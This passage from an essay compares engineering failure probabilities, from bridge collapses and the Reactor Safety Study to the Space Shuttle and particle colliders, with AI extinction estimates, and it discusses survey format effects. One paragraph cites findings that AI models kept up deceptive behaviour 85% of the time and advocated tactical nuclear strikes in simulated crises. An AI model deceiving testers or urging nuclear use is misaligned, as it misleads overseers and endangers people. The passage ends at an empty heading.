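How much error contributes to structural failures depends on where and when people build. Proske cites research in which ignorance caused more than half of bridge collapses before 1900 and almost none today, while the share caused by natural hazards rose from 5% to 30%. Poor design and poor quality control now account for only a small share of collapses in rich countries. Proske and Schmid report much higher collapse rates in some developing countries, where investigators often blame human error and lack of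 training. They argue that if the investigators are right, the safety concept behind modern building standards applies there only to a limited extent.

Human error is hard to include in a calculated failure probability. Proske and Schmid list three estimates of the yearly probability that human error makes a building collapse, ranging from about 6 in a million to nearly 9 in 100. This spread of more than 10,000-fold is discouraging, even though the studies covered different situations. *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983) proposes describing a structure with two separate numbers, one for its theoretical failure probability and one for its proneness to gross error.

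### Machines too reliable to test

Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner, such as the loss of all its flight controls, to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers cannot show this by test flying the aircraft, because even a flawless record would cover too few hours to establish so low a rate.

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it survives n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np). That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, and smaller when p is larger. So after n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, but can't tell from those trials how far below.

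To support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion per hour, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of flight without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating day and night would take more than 340 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers get around this by testing the parts and calculating how likely the whole system is to fail. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the disaster and works backwards through every combination of smaller failures that could cause it. Its branches meet at "and" gates, where all the failures must happen together, and "or" gates, where any one is enough. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two cooling pumps both fail, and tests show that each pump fails once in 1,000 times when operators need it. If the pumps fail independently, engineers multiply the two probabilities at the "and" gate and get one in a million. They need only a few thousand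 tests of each pump to make this estimate.

The weak point in the 1 in 1,000,000 estimate is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a flood or a botched repair to both, the chance of losing both is at least 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and testing the pumps separately will not reveal how often it happens.

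### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear power plant this way began in 1972, when the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted evidence for Congress about extending a nuclear liability law. It recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the American Nuclear Society, the commission's Stephen Hanauer was persuaded but still asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

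The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. It estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, but that was weak evidence for so low a figure, because even three years later the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years in total. By the 3/n rule, 300 reactor-years without a melt show only that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 100. Confirming 1 in 20,000 in the same way would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a melt.

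The NRC expressed more confidence in its press release. It said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living in the general vicinity of a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

After critics objected to the study and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, the commission appointed a review group in 1977. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included both past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the fault-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated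 its uncertainty. Rasmussen's team had allowed for an error of a factor of five either way, based partly on detailed work on only two reactors, which it then extended to 100.

The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned the estimate for the control rods that shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. Tests suggested that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one rod failure in 100 had a cause that disabled all three, the probability would be one in a million. The team had no data to choose between these cases, so it took the geometric mean and got one in a billion.

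Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in two million, so the choice of averaging formula changed the result several hundredfold. The same choice changed the combined estimate of the AI sceptics and the worried experts by a factor of six.

The review group preferred a later calculation that used operating experience. During a test, staff at a German reactor had found its emergency shutdown system out of order. NRC engineers counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. If operators test the system every month, such a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system is out of order at any given moment is then 1/659 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000. That was four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The engineers could thus correct the estimate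 using an incident in which nobody was hurt and no core melted.

Some of the study's inputs were just engineers' opinions. Lewis and colleagues considered this necessary and appropriate, as long as the engineers knew the equipment. They compared such engineers to racecourse handicappers, whose odds closely match the results over the long run. They asked for extra caution about events nobody had relevant experience of, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel.

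The NRC responded on 18 January 1979 with a statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), withdrawing its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Lewis had told the commissioners that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks. The NRC also said that it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. Its staff could still use the calculations to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but anyone comparing nuclear power with other dangers had to state the wide uncertainty and note how hard it is to trust an estimated probability far lower than experience can confirm.

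Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. One melt in a few hundred reactor-years suggests that the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too low, although a single event cannot refute it. The study did much better at ranking dangers. It had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving them enough attention.

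### The Shuttle's many failure rates

NASA's managers had even less basis for their figure of 1 in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle. Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Under the 3/n rule, that record showed only that the risk was probably below 1 in 8 per flight. The managers arrived at their figure by setting aside the record of unmanned rockets, on the grounds that the Shuttle carried people and so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

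A NASA range safety officer had used the flight record that the managers ignored. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Those flights included the first flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. With special care over parts and inspection, the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology of the time. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. Feynman made several judgements to get from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100, but anyone could see and dispute them.

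Feynman treated the Shuttle's main engines similarly. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in all and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the engineers were evidently fixing the problems. He guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise per engine in 500 missions. Known but unsolved faults would add to the risk.

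Others gave very different figures for the same engine. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300, while their managers said 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. All of them had access to the same machine and its test results, but their estimates differed by a factor of at least 1,000.

The working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight was about right. Shuttles flew 135 missions before the programme ended in 2011, and two crews died, on Challenger and Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

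### Evidence that comes before the disaster

A failure rate for an engine is more believable when its makers have watched the parts break and know why. Feynman writes that engineers usually build an aircraft engine from the bottom up. They test the materials first, then parts such as bearings, and then the whole engine, and they correct faults at each stage. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, so when cracks appeared in the turbine blades, engineers struggled to tell whether heat, vibration or flaws in the metal had caused them.

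Near-misses are a second source of evidence, if people interpret them correctly. Before a failed seal destroyed the Space Shuttle Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, once to a third of a seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed because the beam was never supposed to crack.

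After a collapse, engineers and officials can change what they build. Proske describes a boom in cable bridges in France that began around 1830 and produced more than 200 within a few years. The boom ended in 1850, when a cable bridge at Angers collapsed and killed over 200 people. More recently, Norway closed 14 timber bridges as a precaution after the timber bridge at Tretten collapsed. Proske estimates that the collapse rate for bridges falls by a factor of nearly five per century. He doubts this process will ever be complete, because new materials and designs can bring new dangers.

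AI developers have some evidence of this kind, because they can test existing models and study how they misbehave. But they have no agreed fault tree from those failures to human extinction, so someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% is usually judging the whole chain at once. Rasmussen's team, by contrast, guessed at individual steps that its engineers understood. According to Lewis and colleagues, nobody on the team offered a personal probability for the core melt itself.

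## Are the two numbers the same kind of quantity?

An engineer's failure probability and a p(doom) follow the same mathematical rules. For example, the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't add up to 1. But the rules don't determine what a probability measures. Philosophers have proposed several answers, including frequencies and degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that these may be accounts of different concepts. If so, two people can both use "10%" correctly and mean different things by it.

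### Probabilities for things that happen once

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in the 1920s, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, measured beliefs by the bets a person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 8:15 train is late. If a commuter is equally willing to buy or sell that ticket for 30 cents, her probability of a late train is 30%. Now suppose she would also buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the train is on time. A stranger can buy both tickets from her for 90 cents, and she will have to pay out $1 whether or not the train is late. She can rule out guaranteed losses like this only if her prices follow the rules of probability. Philosophers call beliefs that follow those rules coherent.

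This argument doesn't require the train to run more than once, so it applies to extinction too, although nobody could collect on that bet. It also shows how someone could lose money by holding both of the inconsistent AI Impacts medians, 5% for disaster from any AI advance and 10% for disaster from loss of control alone. A stranger could buy a ticket on the first from her for 5 cents and sell her a ticket on the second for 10 cents. He would keep 5 cents at no risk, because whenever he had to pay her, she would have to pay him as well.

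Coherence is a weak test, however. A person can assign extinction a probability of 0.1% or 99% and pass, as long as her other beliefs are consistent with that number. Ramsey and de Finetti's argument shows that a p(doom) can be a genuine probability, but not that it is a good estimate.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more practical case in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a space expert who concludes that people are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050. They are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the chances are very different. A space agency might act differently if the chance of a Mars landing is 5% than if it is 25%, and "unlikely" covers both. Alexander argues that experts who avoid numbers become harder to understand. He also points out that an oil trader would do better in the long run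 using a skilled forecasting team's 17% chance of a president's impeachment than using a random number. If critics still refuse to call the 17% a probability, he suggests they call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

People also need such numbers to weigh decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who recently joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 multiplied by a world population of more than eight billion. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so Gowers can use it even though he says he is far too uncertain to argue for a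 particular view of the risk. But someone still has to judge whether mathematicians could achieve the 0.1-point cut, and there is no record of similar cuts to count.

The JCSS asks engineers, too, to read calculated failure probabilities as degrees of belief. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) notes that NASA had no large statistical trials of the Space Shuttle before Challenger, so he regards the difference between NASA's evidence and the evidence about AI as one of degree. He adds that people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. He concedes that the engineers who argued against launching Challenger had an advantage over AI researchers, because they had designed the system they expected to fail.

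### Three ways to justify a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to a particular use of them. If a government restricts what people may do because of a probability, they argue, it has to be able to explain where the number came from. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic:

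- **Induction.** The forecaster counts what happened in a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers.
- **Deduction.** The forecaster calculates the answer from a model that both sides trust. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel.
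- **Subjective judgement.** The forecaster offers an opinion and asks others to trust it because of her track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reference classes, models and forecasters' track records all fail as a basis for estimating the probability of AI extinction. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Some researchers predict when AI will match humans using models that assume it needs about as much computation as a brain. These models don't cover loss of control, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider their assumptions tenuous. They also doubt that success at forecasting elections or wars shows that someone can forecast something so different. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes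 p(doom) more seriously but agrees that there is no standard method for calculating it.

They contrast AI with asteroids. Nobody has ever observed an impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, yet scientists can estimate how often one should happen:

1. They record thousands of small impacts and work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises.
2. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have seen.
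3. They use data from nuclear weapons tests, and some physics, to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.
4. They read off the expected frequency of impacts above that energy.

This method combines counting with a trusted model, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives an example of extending a trend without the physics. Researchers had compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks. Titotal extended the line to an attack that kills everyone, and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. He advises readers not to take this very seriously.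 The line fitted the data over three powers of ten, and he had to extend it over another seven. A very slight downward curve would make the answer at least 1,000 times lower.

Models of human behaviour can also give very different answers. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. Two of the sources used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and one estimate was more than ten million times the other.

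Forecasters of AI risk often split the disaster into steps and multiply the chances, much as engineers do with a fault tree. To show how this can go wrong, Titotal cites a 2015 estimate by the election analyst Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been wrong. His mistake was probably to ignore that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Engineers make the same mistake when they treat two cooling pumps as independent, but they can look up how often both pumps have failed together, while no such data exist for the steps to AI extinction.

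### Where bridges, reactors and AI fall on the scale

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that having a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". Their scale starts with coin tosses, where past experience is a highly reliable guide. Car accidents come next, where an insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which data it uses. Geopolitical events, such as a country leaving the eurozone, are much further along the scale, and AI extinction is further still.

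Failure rates for ordinary bridges are similar in kind to car accident rates, because engineers have records of many similar bridges. Proske's median calculated failure probability also roughly matches the median observed collapse rate. Estimates for a new kind of bridge are less like accident rates because there are fewer similar bridges to compare it with. Suspension bridges hung from wire cables were still fairly new when the one at Angers, France, collapsed in 1850.

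The failure rate of a new type of reactor is even harder to estimate from direct counts. Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count, so the reactor as a whole had no good reference class. Most of its parts did, because operators had years of experience with pumps and valves.

There is some evidence about the parts of AI risk too. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a finding that AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. Another analysis found that models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These are measured frequencies, but Lohn points out that experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive, how society would respond, or how far leaders in a nuclear crisis would defer to an AI's advice. Engineers can also test a pump for almost exactly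 the failure they fear in the plant, whereas a model deceiving a tester is much less like a model ending humanity.

So AI extinction is far from bridges on this scale, and that matters even if Price is right that the difference is only one of degree. But if similarity is a matter of degree, the strength of the evidence should be too. A distant reference class can still support a rough estimate with a very wide range. Alexander uses such a class when he argues that most technologies have not destroyed the world, so nobody's p(doom) should start at 50%.

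Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement of the kind they criticise when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This compares two probabilities of AI catastrophe, and they have no reference class, trusted model or track record for either. Their argument is much stronger against precise numbers than against all judgements about the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more for extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave less than 0.12%. Nobody could honestly present a number from that range as a measurement.

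### Per flight, per year, or per what?

Even if both numbers are degrees of belief, an engineering failure rate is given per unit of exposure, such as a flight, an hour or a year of running one reactor, and a p(doom) is not. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors should expect a melt about every 200 years, or every 400 years if it closed half of them.

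If the risk r is the same for every unit of exposure, and the units are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n units is 1 − (1 − r)^n. A forecaster could use this formula to convert a 10% chance of extinction over ten years into a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. But the result assumes that every year is equally dangerous, and years may be the wrong unit. The danger might depend on how many powerful systems companies train, or how widely they use them. It might depend almost entirely on the first system that can improve itself without human help. In that case, halving the number of AI companies could delay the danger without halving it.

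*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability can be informative if its time horizon, endpoint, evidence and assumptions about deployment are clear. Even then, the estimate would not be a rate, because listeners couldn't use it to work out how the risk would change if companies deployed twice as many systems.

### Estimates that change what people do

A government that hears a p(doom) might affect whether humanity survives, whereas a passenger who reads an airline's accident rate doesn't affect whether her plane crashes. Beard and colleagues note that people who take a threat more seriously may do more to prevent it. They generally assume that people will keep reducing a risk about as much as they were when it was assessed, and they suspect that this assumption makes most estimates too high.

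Publishing an honest estimate of extinction risk could make the estimate out of date. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction if companies carry on as they are, and a 2% chance if governments enforce strict limits. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, so her overall estimate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2%, or 11%. She publishes it, ministers are alarmed, and she now thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will enforce limits. Her overall estimate falls to 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

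Engineers also respond to their own numbers. An engineer who calculates that a beam is too weak specifies a stronger one. But she then recalculates the failure probability for the new design, so it is always clear which design a probability describes. The researcher could do something similar by publishing her 20% and 2% along with the policies each is based on.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI has no baseline of inaction against which to estimate risk. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody will try to deflect them, because asteroids arrive whatever people do. Climate scientists can compare policies with a future in which nobody makes a special effort to cut emissions. But AI exists only through human activity, the reader said, and companies try to make it controllable anyway in order to sell it. The reader concluded that a probabilistic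 approach to AI extinction was useless. That conclusion goes too far, since a forecaster can compare two specified policies without deciding which of them counts as doing nothing. The asteroid estimate also leaves out the chance that humanity would deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, which, as titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate.

### How much evidence lies behind 25%?

Two identical probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a fair coin and a coin that you suspect is biased, though you don't know which way. You would give heads a 50% probability for both. If each coin then landed heads ten times in a row, you would still give heads 50% on the next flip of the first coin, provided you were certain it was fair. For the second coin, you would now give heads 11/12, or about 92%, if you had started out thinking that every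 possible bias was equally likely. The 50% for the fair coin has much more weight of evidence behind it, which roughly means that new information would change it less.

Alexander doesn't think a probability has to convey how much evidence lies behind it. It describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask. He accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about elections or space travel. This is a fair defence of the concept, but people who see a p(doom) in a headline usually can't ask its author about the evidence. Readers of an accident rate can get much of that information from the published counts. For example, one more accident in 2025 would have raised IATA's rate only from 1.32 to 1.34 per million flights.

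Estimates of AI extinction hardly changed in the adversarial collaboration, even though they have so little evidence behind them. A probability can be stable because a lot of evidence supports it, or because nobody expects to see informative evidence soon. Beard and colleagues explain why the second reason is common with existential risks. In most sciences the data soon outweigh a researcher's starting belief, but data on existential risks are so sparse that the starting belief has a disproportionate effect on the answer.

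Lohn proposes that experts report the weight of evidence separately, and illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. What can you say about the next roll?

- You are sure of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Two sides are definitely blank, and any of the other four could show a star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
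- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility, here 3/6, measures your ignorance. If you inspected the other three sides of the die, both numbers would equal the probability.

For AI, an expert would divide 100% into three parts: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), her certainty that it won't (N), and her ignorance (I). Belief is then C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which ignores the unknown part and extrapolates from the known one. He shows that the worried group's starting figure of 25% could come from very different states of mind:

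| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The two experts' probabilities respond differently to new evidence. Suppose each expert finds evidence that raises her certainty of a catastrophe by 0.001. The ignorant expert's probability rises from 25% to 40%, because 0.002/0.005 is 0.4. The well-informed expert has no ignorance left, so she must take the 0.001 from her certainty that nothing will happen, and her probability rises only to 25.1%. An engineer's failure rate for a common type of pump resembles the well-informed expert's 25%. Most estimates of AI extinction are probably more like the ignorant expert's, though the published figures don't show how much more.

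Lohn also shows that the two sides of the adversarial collaboration could in theory have agreed completely about the evidence for a catastrophe. Even with the same Belief of 0.0005, the sceptics could still have reached 0.1% and the worried group 25% if the sceptics were much surer of the evidence against. Nobody asked the participants the questions that would show whether this was so. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

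These are good questions, but the answers would be guesses too. Lohn admits that experts have had less practice at estimating Belief than probability, and that he is trying to quantify the unknowable, just as people do with p(doom). The result also depends on how an analyst combines the experts' estimates. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and assign nothing to ignorance. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4%, while another, which treats their disagreement as ignorance, gives 32%.

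### When the calculation itself is wrong

A calculated probability has a hidden condition, which is that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to remove it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is normally the only part included in a safety report. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The first part of the sum is still about one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. Your total is about one in ten million, 100 times the reported figure. In their example, Ord and colleagues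 use a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, which gives a total of just over one in a million.

For most arguments, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw can be in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Their model had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

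Their main case is the particle collider. Some people feared that colliders could create a black hole, or a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many of them more violent, without destroying the Moon or the stars. For a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, one team used this argument to calculate a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

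When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

In 2008 physicists used several arguments in sequence to assess whether black holes made at the larger collider, at CERN, would be dangerous. First, established physics implies that any such black hole would vanish almost at once. If that is wrong, a second argument suggests that stable black holes made by cosmic rays would have been trapped inside the Earth long ago. If that fails too, very dense stars would have captured similar black holes, and the dangerous kinds would have destroyed those stars. Ord and colleagues think this makes the case for safety much stronger, since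 all the arguments would have to fail together. As with the pumps, having several arguments helps only to the extent that they don't share a flaw.

One of those physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small adds almost nothing to the sum, so if there is any realistic chance that the argument is flawed, nearly all the remaining risk comes from that chance.

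A critic could object that the same formula makes anything look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do it, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world. titotal warns about a related mistake, imagining a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and says, out of modesty, that Yellowstone has a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Doubt about a calculation is a reason to raise a tiny probability, but it doesn't show by how much.

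Doubt about the argument has much less effect on a number like 10%. Suppose someone's argument for a 10% chance of AI extinction has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%, or 6.4%. The doubt about this argument is 400 times as great as in the one-in-a-billion example, yet it lowers the estimate by only about a third.

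Hubinger's 10% corresponds to P(X) in the formula if he has already allowed for the chance that his reasoning is wrong, as a sincere personal probability should. An engineer's calculated failure rate corresponds to P(X|A). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that anyone who follows Bostrom's advice and includes doubts about a model in the final figure must guess, because no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. Engineers would have to guess too. In the one-in-a-billion example, about 99% of the estimated total risk comes from multiplying two guesses, the chance that the calculation is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is. An engineer can avoid both guesses by publishing only the one-in-a-billion figure, but that figure leaves out the most likely way for the catastrophe to happen.

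## How do lay audiences read the numbers?

Most people see p(doom) as a single number in a headline, without its definitions. The best evidence on what such people mean by a probability of extinction comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which put its tournament's questions to 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median answers of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he wondered at first whether the tournament had been worth the trouble, since "we could have just asked random people on the internet".

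The institute then asked the same people again in a different way. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI was 1 in 30 million.

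The second median for AI is 600,000 times lower than the first. Among the eight billion people now alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government might reorganise its whole budget around the first risk and ignore the second.

However, the ratio between the median answers to the two questions hardly changed. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first round and half in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady view of AI's share of the danger, but almost no fixed view of how big the danger is.

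### Why did the answers fall so far?

The examples may have lowered the answers through anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. If so, the second set of answers is the distorted one.

Alternatively, the percentage scale may have pushed the first answers up, as a reader argued in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The reader said that people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%, and "1 in X" used for things like lotteries. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, though they are equal.

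It is also possible that neither answer was really an estimate. Karger recalls a podcast on which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and, when asked whether that meant zero, replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Few people would call a 15% chance of everyone dying optimistic, so she may have used the number to mean something like "on the low side". Survey respondents who wanted to say "possible but very unlikely" could likewise have written 2% on one form and 1 in 30 million on the other without feeling they had changed their minds.

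The 2% is also suspect because asking about extinction may itself raise the answer. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it.

In one variation, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that was left. Karger thinks they may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, they do not seem to have held a settled belief near 1 in 30 million, because they could have given that answer whatever examples they saw.

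The original survey changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Another reader of the announcement proposed splitting them. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. Another would answer "1 in X" after seeing mostly everyday events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). With a third group that saw no examples at all, the explanations would predict roughly these answers for AI extinction:

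| Source of the gap | "1 in X", no examples | "1 in X", everyday examples | Percentages, rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examples | near the original 2% | between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100 | far below 1% |
| The percentage scale | far below 1% | far below 1% | near the original 2% |
| A wish to say "very unlikely" | any large X | near the rarest example | near the rarest example |

The top and bottom rows are hard to tell apart, so the experimenter would also need a question without numbers. She could ask people to rank the likelihood of AI extinction against events such as a death by lightning and a newborn becoming president. Someone who answered 2% but ranked extinction below death by lightning probably never believed the 2%, unless they greatly overestimate the risk from lightning. Morris lists such comparisons among the methods the institute might try.

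When Karger gave his interview in September 2024, the institute had not repeated the exercise with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who had blamed the percentage scale agreed, but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be very large. If the new format cut the AI experts' median by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by 1,000, the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000, nearly eliminating the disagreement between the two groups.

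Researchers can test which format works better when they know the right answer. Karger described an experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. To illustrate the approach, Karger gave the example of asking people how likely a person is to die from lightning or a falling fridge, then comparing their answers with the true rates. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. It is harder to establish whether a format that helps with such risks also helps with extinction.

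### The same patients on two scales

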